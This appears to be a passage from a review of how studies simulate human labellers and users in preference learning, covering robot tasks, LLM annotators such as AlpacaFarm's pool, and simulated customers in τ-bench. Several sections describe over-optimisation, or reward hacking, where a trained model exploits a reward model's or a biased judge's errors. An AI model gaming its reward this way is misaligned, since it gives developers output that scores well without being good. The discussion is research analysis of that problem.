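- The researchers behind *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* found oracle labels ineffective with every baseline method, even in large numbers, so they used the human labels from the 2023 study instead.
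- With IQL and the transformer, Yuan and colleagues got 23 from crowd labels, whereas Kim and colleagues had got 85 from their own.

The teams used different code and, in some cases, different labels, so the source of the conflict is unclear. A ranking that depends on this dataset has little value.

The 2026 paper's own method, VOTP, starts from only ten labelled pairs. It compares videos of new pairs with those ten and uses the similarities to generate thousands more labels. Over seven datasets, the average score was 78.6 with oracle labels and 75.5 with human labels. In that table, two robot-arm tasks, sliding a plate and sweeping a puck into a hole, have the same oracle average of 57.6 and the same spread of 5.4. Both averages match the main results, but the spread for sweeping is 7.4 there, so the researchers probably copied the wrong spread, which doesn't affect the overall average.

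The whole gap between the two kinds of label comes from the two walker datasets, where switching from oracle to human labels lowered the score from 108.1 to 90.8 on one and from 66.3 to 59.4 on the other. On the remaining five datasets, the averages were 75.2 with oracle labels and 75.6 with human ones. The score of 90.8 was below the 100.7 that an agent with no reward reached on the same dataset. The human labels for that dataset came from the 2023 study by Kim and colleagues, who collected 100 of them and whose agents did well. VOTP had only ten labels to copy from, so a few unusual answers could badly distort its results.

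With oracle labels, VOTP had the highest average of nine methods on the robot-arm tasks. On the three walking and hopping datasets, also with oracle labels, it averaged 93.4, slightly behind the 95.8 of LiRE, a method that learns from ranked lists of clips. The researchers tested only VOTP when they compared oracle and human labels, so it is unclear whether either ranking would hold with people. They also compared VOTP with one of the other eight methods on a real robot arm, using five labels from a person for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer. VOTP lifted the banana in eight of ten attempts and opened the drawer in seven of ten, while the other method succeeded in five of ten on each task. This agrees with the simulated ranking, but with only ten attempts per task, chance could account for much of the difference.

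### Simulating on one task and testing people on another

Other studies use a simulated labeller for some tasks and people for another. In *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024), people can explain their choices in writing. A language model, GPT-4, identifies the features that an explanation mentions, such as speed or distance, and whether the person approved of them. The system finds the matching moments in the preferred clip and raises or lowers their learned reward.

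The simulated tests used Reacher, a task with a robot arm and a target, and Cheetah, a two-legged runner. An oracle with a 10% error rate supplied the preferences. It explained them by flagging moments when speed or distance to the target crossed a threshold, so the tests did not involve writing or reading text. With 200 queries, the method learned faster than ordinary preference learning did with 400.

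The human test used a different robot, which had to reach a goal in a corridor without making three people uncomfortable. Two groups of 20 participants each answered 400 queries in total. The robot trained with explanations reached a reward of just over 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the one trained on preferences alone.

The method performed best in both settings, which is encouraging, particularly because real explanations were far less tidy than simulated ones. Participants who had a preference explained it only 61% of the time. Holk and colleagues checked GPT-4's readings against a human reader's and found that it had identified the features correctly in 86% of cases and the approval or disapproval in 77%.

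But the labeller, the task and the number of queries all changed between the two tests. If the advantage had disappeared in the corridor, nobody could have told whether the human labellers or the new task caused it. Running the simulated labeller in the corridor too would have shown how well it predicted the result with people.

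## Language models as simulated annotators and users

The labellers for robots and games start from a number, such as a speed, a distance or a score. A chatbot's answer has no comparable measure of quality, since a word count, for example, does not show whether the advice is sound. Researchers who simulate people's judgements of text therefore replace the hand-written scoring rule with a second language model. Some prompt a general-purpose model to choose the better of two answers, as in the shopping experiment where Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customer. Others use the output of a reward model trained to predict human labels as the score.

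Both kinds of labeller carry some information about people, because the reward model learned from people's choices and the general-purpose model learned from a vast amount of their writing. A formula that scores walking, by contrast, contains only what its designer put into it.

The disadvantage is that researchers can't list a language model's errors in advance. Anyone can read the Walker2D reward formula and work out that a robot standing still earns 1,000 points an episode. A language model's criteria for judging behaviour are spread over billions of parameters, so researchers find its faults only by testing and can't tell how many they have missed.

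### A reward model as the labeller

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used a reward model to develop a way of training language models from fewer labels. The model in training was a version of Google's Gemma with about nine billion parameters. The simulated labeller was a much larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. An answer to a prompt takes the place of a segment, and training runs in batches:

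1. The system takes 64 prompts from a set of 200,000 on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics.
2. Gemma writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the system selects two of them for comparison.
3. The labeller gives each of the two answers a score.
4. The labeller turns the scores into a probability and draws a choice at random.
5. The system adjusts its own reward model, built from a copy of Gemma, to fit the choices. It then adjusts Gemma to give answers that this reward model favours.

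The probability in the fourth step comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, with the two scores in place of the summed rewards. B-Pref's Stoc labeller draws its choices in the same way, but how random they are depends on the units of the reward. If the Gemini reward model was trained on human choices in the usual way, the scale of its scores reflects how consistently people chose, so the randomness of choices drawn from those scores has some basis in human behaviour.

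The most efficient version of the method selects the pair of answers for which the predictions of 100 variants of its reward model differ most. For a prompt about whether a comment on water-rich foods expressed a positive or negative sentiment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

The researchers measured success by the win rate, which is the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that the labeller would choose the trained model's answer over the original model's. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the new method matched a conventional one that had used 200,000, all of them about the original model's answers. Asghari and colleagues also project that the new method with a million choices would match the conventional one with a billion, but this projection extends fitted curves well beyond the data.

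### Is a more complex labeller more realistic?

No people labelled answers in these experiments or judged the finished models. Asghari and colleagues argue that the results are still more likely to carry over to people because the labeller is much larger than the models it trains. Its choices reflect behaviour far more complex than a Gemma model's, just as human choices may be more complex than a language model can capture.

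Using a language model as the labeller does address a weakness of the robot experiments, where the reward functions were often simple enough for a reward model to learn almost perfectly. When the reward model cannot copy the labeller exactly, some error remains however many labels it is trained on, and the training method has to cope with that error. The same is surely true when the labellers are people. A method that works only when the reward model can match the labeller exactly should fail when tested with a language model as the labeller.

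But two labellers can be equally complex and still favour different responses. The Gemini labeller's standards may also be easier for the Gemma reward model to learn than a person's, since Gemini and Gemma are both language models from the same company.

The labeller's choice rule is also much simpler than its scoring rule. It draws every choice from the Bradley-Terry probability, the same assumption used to train the reward model. Because each answer gets a single score, if half of a group wants a short answer and half wants a thorough one, the labeller can only represent them as one person who is unsure which to choose.

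The same labeller also calculates the win rates. If it is biased towards some style of answer, a model that learns to exploit this will get a higher win rate, and the more efficient method will probably learn to do so sooner. The tenfold saving is therefore good evidence about how quickly each method learns the Gemini labeller's preferences. It might well hold for people too, since a person can choose more easily between "positive" and "Neutral" than between two ways of saying "positive", but only human labels could confirm that.

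### Ranking methods in AlpacaFarm

In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois, Li and colleagues ran an early test of whether such results carry over to human feedback. They trained and judged models with simulated labels, repeated the process with human labels and human judges, and compared the resulting rankings of the training methods.

AlpacaFarm simulated human labellers with a pool of 13 annotators, each a prompt for one of three OpenAI models: five for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for the older Davinci003. The prompts differed in format and worked examples. One instructed GPT-4 to prefer long answers and another to prefer short ones. For the training labels, the researchers also replaced half of the annotators' choices with random ones, which reversed a quarter of all labels. A thousand simulated labels cost \$6, compared with \$300 from crowd workers.

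Without the coin tosses, the pool of simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three people on 65% of pairs, close to the 66% for a fourth person. Both figures are low, since guessing would give 50%. The simulated annotators' agreement with people may also be slightly inflated, because the researchers kept only the 16 of 34 candidate workers who agreed most with the researchers' own answers, and later removed one who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time.

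All the methods started from the same small language model. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. Best-of-1,024 generates 1,024 answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest. Expert iteration trains the model to imitate answers chosen this way, and Binary FeedME trains it to imitate the preferred answer in each labelled pair. The win rate is the percentage of instructions on which the judges preferred a model's answer to Davinci003's.

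| Method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Starting model | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | 37.9 |

The order is the same in both columns, but the gains over the starting model are less consistent. PPO gained about 10 points in simulation and 11 with people. Expert iteration gained 5 points in simulation but only 1.4 with people, which is within the margin of error. Binary FeedME made no difference in simulation and lost 6 points with people.

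Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between the two sets of results, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That figure includes finished models such as GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which the researchers did not train, so the results for those models compare only the judges. Without them, the correlation is 0.94 over six models, two of which learned from written examples instead of preferences. The evidence about preference learning is therefore that the other four ranked in the same order in both sets of results, which would happen by chance once in 24 times. The researchers left two other methods out of the human test because they had done badly in simulation, so nobody knows whether people would have rejected them too.

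The best PPO settings for simulated labels did not carry over to human labels. PPO includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the suitable penalty was ten times larger with human labels than with simulated ones. Copying the simulated setting would have let the model drift much further than the researchers thought wise.

Having people compare one finished model with Davinci003 on 805 instructions cost only \$242. At that price, checking several of the Gemma models from the 2026 experiments would have cost about a thousand dollars.

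### Why a less accurate labeller was more realistic

Although the coin tosses made the simulated labels worse, they made the training more like training with people. When a model trains against a reward model trained on human labels, its win rate with human judges first rises and then falls, because the model begins to exploit the reward model's errors. Researchers call this over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking. Dubois and colleagues found the same rise and fall with their noisy pool, but not with a single GPT-4 prompt that gave the same answer every time.

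| Labeller | How often one answer differed from a majority of three | Did over-optimisation appear? | Human win rate of the PPO model it trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | Yes | 55% |
| Pool with coin tosses | 43% | Yes | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 10% | No | 50% |

Using only the GPT-4 labeller would have suggested that models could train for much longer than was safe with human labels. That labeller also ranked best-of-1,024 far above PPO, the reverse of the result with people. Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which gives the trained model more errors to exploit. In a further test, randomly flipping labels caused most of the effect, and varying the prompts caused less.

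The last column shows that a good simulator for research can be a poor source of labels. When people judged the results, the model trained on the noisy pool did no better than the starting model, which had a win rate of 44%. The consistent GPT-4 labels produced a much better model. A developer who wants a good model should use the most accurate labels available, but a researcher studying what will happen with human labels also needs some human inconsistency. The three OpenAI models are long out of date, but this problem may have grown if newer models give more consistent answers.

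Random errors are easy to imitate by randomising some labels. The researchers also looked for systematic biases. People preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%, while people preferred answers containing lists 69% of the time and the simulated annotators 63%. The simulated annotators also tended to favour the first answer and answers written by the model doing the judging, two biases that seemed specific to them. The researchers randomised the order of answers to address the first bias and gave all methods the same training data to control for the second. They acknowledge that there may be other biases they have not identified.

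In one comparison, a vote of four simulated answers differed from a vote of four people on 38% of pairs. Voting should cancel much of the random error, so some of this disagreement probably reflects different standards between simulated annotators and people, although a vote of four people is itself far from certain.

### Learning an expert's judgement from a few examples

Some writing is so specialised that few people can judge it, and each judgement takes a long time. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied how well models can be trained with a small number of expert judgements. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories and a larger one, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write plans for research experiments on AI alignment.

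In both cases, the "expert" was a stronger language model, a version of Claude Opus, which wrote a detailed assessment of a text and gave it a score. A second copy of the model in training acted as a proxy for the expert and supplied the reward. The proxy's judgement became less reliable as the writing model changed, so the researchers repeatedly stopped training, collected new expert assessments and updated the proxy. They either improved its instructions or trained it further on the expert's assessments (fine-tuning).

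The researchers first trained each writer directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 assessments. This raised the expert's scores for the stories by 39 points. A method that used fewer assessments and raised the scores by about 31 points would recover 80% of the possible gain.

| How the proxy learned from the expert | Stories: share of gain recovered | Research plans: share of gain recovered |
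|---|---|---|
| Given only the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Better instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer assessments | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning | 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Fine-tuning was clearly the most effective. For the research plans, better instructions did not improve on the untrained proxy. A proxy that learned only from the expert's scores, without the expert's written reasons, was much easier to exploit, and story quality began to fall within 200 training steps of each update.

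Ye and Benton acknowledge that a language model is a simplified stand-in for a human expert. The simplification probably helps the proxy in particular, because one language model is learning to reproduce another's written reasoning. People's explanations can be much less complete, as they were in the corridor experiment by Holk and colleagues.

Even the reduced numbers of assessments are large for a person. The method based on better instructions used about 3,000 assessments of stories of roughly 1,000 words. At five minutes each, reading and assessing them would take 250 hours, most of it spent choosing between proxies and checking for over-optimisation. A human expert also could not have supplied the 100,000 assessments needed to find out how much gain was possible, so the percentages in the table depend on a simulated expert.

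When the direct training continued for too long, the writer's output collapsed into a narrow range, and the researchers had to stop it manually. The expert scored each story separately and so could not lower a story's score for resembling earlier ones. An editor reading the stories in sequence would object to the repetition fairly quickly. The simulated user who counted visits to a favourite region had the same weakness.

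### Robot behaviour judged from images

Models that accept images can judge clips of robots, so they can be compared with the older rule-based labellers. In *TREND*, Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a task description and images from two clips, and asked which clip was better. The tasks were opening a drawer, pressing a button and using a hammer.

In the drawer task, 36.4% of the labels were wrong. In the other two, the error rate reached 50%, which is no better than guessing. Huang and colleagues blame the unfamiliar look of simulated scenes, poor camera angles and the models' difficulty in following events over time. Gemini 1.5 Flash is now an old model, and its successors may well do better.

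If errors are random, a label that is wrong 36.4% of the time carries only about a twentieth as much information as a perfect one. Huang and colleagues' method is designed to find the correct labels. It trains three reward models, each on the 60% of labels that best fit another model's predictions. It also gives the agent one to three expert demonstrations to learn from. On the drawer task, the method succeeded in about 90% of attempts, compared with about 20% for an earlier method that treats every label as correct and about 40% for that earlier method with a demonstration added.

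Huang and colleagues also tested their method with a scripted labeller that reversed 20, 30 or 40% of its answers at random. At 40%, the method still succeeded in over 80% of attempts on all three tasks. With labels from the vision-language model, it performed poorly on the button and hammer tasks. The simulated error rates stopped just short of the point where the labels became useless. The language model's mistakes may also have a pattern, like the errors on similar images in the study of feature-dependent noise, but the researchers do not report which clips it got wrong.

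The language model's 36% error rate is presumably the share of its labels that contradict the simulator's reward. By that measure, the crowd in the first round of Metcalf and colleagues' walker experiment was wrong about as often, if ties count as errors. The error rate therefore does not show that the model is a poor substitute for people. It would be a good substitute if it disagreed with the reward on the same clips as people do, but Huang and colleagues collected no human labels for those clips to check this.

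### Simulated customers

A labeller for text usually reads finished answers. In tests of customer-service agents, a language model often plays the customer as well, so its behaviour affects the conversation it later rates. In τ-bench, a widely used set of tests, a language model plays a customer with instructions to, for example, book a flight from New York to Seattle, and the agent can look up and change the company's records. A fixed rule then compares the final database with the expected one.

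In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline and shop customers in 165 of these tasks. They compared the people with 31 language models that played the same role with the same agent.

The simulated customers were much easier to deal with. Of GPT-4o's messages, 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers tended to give all the relevant details at once, and when the agent made a mistake they were more likely to try another approach than to complain. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

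The researchers combined these comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. For each kind of behaviour, they calculated

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H},$$

where $M$ is the rate for the model and $H$ the rate for people. GPT-4o's politeness, for example, scores about 48. The index averages four groups of such scores with a measure of how closely the agent's success rates match and a measure of how closely the ratings match. One group of people compared with another scored 92.7. The best simulated customer, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and four models specially trained to imitate users or people scored between 47 and 67.

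The index compares averages, so it can miss differences in variety. For example, half of all customers might be polite in 30% of their messages and the other half in none. A simulator in which every customer is polite in 15% of messages would get a perfect score for politeness without exposing the agent to any customer who is never polite.

People rated the agent after each conversation, and language models rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale, and its overall score by 18%. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. Overrating harms preference learning mainly when it varies, for instance if a language model gives especially high ratings to agents that write as it does. A constant excess cancels out when a labeller compares two conversations.

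People often disagreed with τ-bench's fixed rule about the same conversations. Of the conversations that failed the rule, people considered 71% successful, and of those that passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the rule misses much of what users care about. For example, it treats a correct refusal under company policy the same way as a completed booking. But people may also be wrong in some of these cases. A customer cannot see the database and may leave satisfied even though the agent has changed the wrong order, much as viewers accepted the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

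### Why a good assistant can be a poor customer

The politeness may result from the way developers train assistants. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, point out that the answers people prefer from a model differ from the answers they would give themselves. Preference training, in its standard form, aims for

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

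where $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ before training, $r(y)$ is how much people like the answer, and $\beta$ here controls how far training can move the model. Suppose people write curt and polite replies equally often, and the model starts by matching them. If polite replies earn 2 more than curt ones and $\beta$ is 1, the trained model will be polite 88% of the time. A model that starts out matching people can remain a perfect match only if people like all their own answers equally.

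The researchers tested this with only human-written answers, so that machine-written training text could not explain the result. Models trained to favour either the answers people preferred or the less popular ones predicted new human answers less well than models trained on all the answers equally. This result concerns what a model writes and does not show that it judges badly, since a model trained on preferences may still predict well which answers people like. The same model could therefore be reasonable as a simulated annotator but unconvincing as a simulated user.

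The evidence that changing the instructions helps is mixed. When Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a more lifelike role for GPT-5-mini, some of its behaviours moved closer to people's, but its index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Yuan, Lin and colleagues found that training on human writing worked better than instructions. However, the models trained to imitate people did poorly as customers, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' weakness at following complex instructions.

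### Differences between groups of speakers

A simulated customer might resemble some people more than others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested this in *Lost in Simulation* (2026) with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They recruited about 40 people for most groups and gave each person four of 18 shopping tasks from τ-bench. GPT-4o was the agent in every run and also played the customer in the simulated ones.

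The 18 tasks covered six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it had completed in all five. The calibration error in the table is the average gap, across the six levels, between the agent's success rates with people and with simulated customers. All these participants were aged 18 to 34.

| Group | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
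| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

Success rates did not differ statistically significantly between countries, but they did between the two American groups. Across all ages, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people. The analysis controlled for education and experience with AI, but it could not separate dialect from race because the researchers recruited white speakers of one dialect and black speakers of the other.

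The simulated success rate averaged 50% across the six levels by design. This almost exactly matched the result for speakers of Standard American English, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the average. The calibration error for this group across all ages was still 11.7. A developer who looked only at the average would have thought the simulation accurate for this group and would have had no warning about the other group.

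Part of the calibration error probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task will fail five times in a row about one time in six, and the task would then count as impossible. People succeeded in 31% of the supposedly impossible tasks, and repeated simulated runs might have succeeded in some of them too. This cannot explain the differences between groups, since every group did tasks from the same set. It also doesn't easily explain why American participants succeeded in only 39% of the tasks with a simulated rate of 60%.

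The choice of simulated customer also mattered. Over all 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. If two agents' success rates differ by less than this gap of 8.9 percentage points, testing them with different simulated customers could rank them in the wrong order.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations of each kind to see what went wrong. With simulated customers, the agent alone was at fault in 49% of failures and the customer in 40%. With people, the agent was at fault in about 24% and the customer in 62%, often because someone had misunderstood the task or followed only part of the instructions. An agent trained on simulated conversations would get plenty of practice avoiding its own mistakes but much less practice helping customers who make mistakes.
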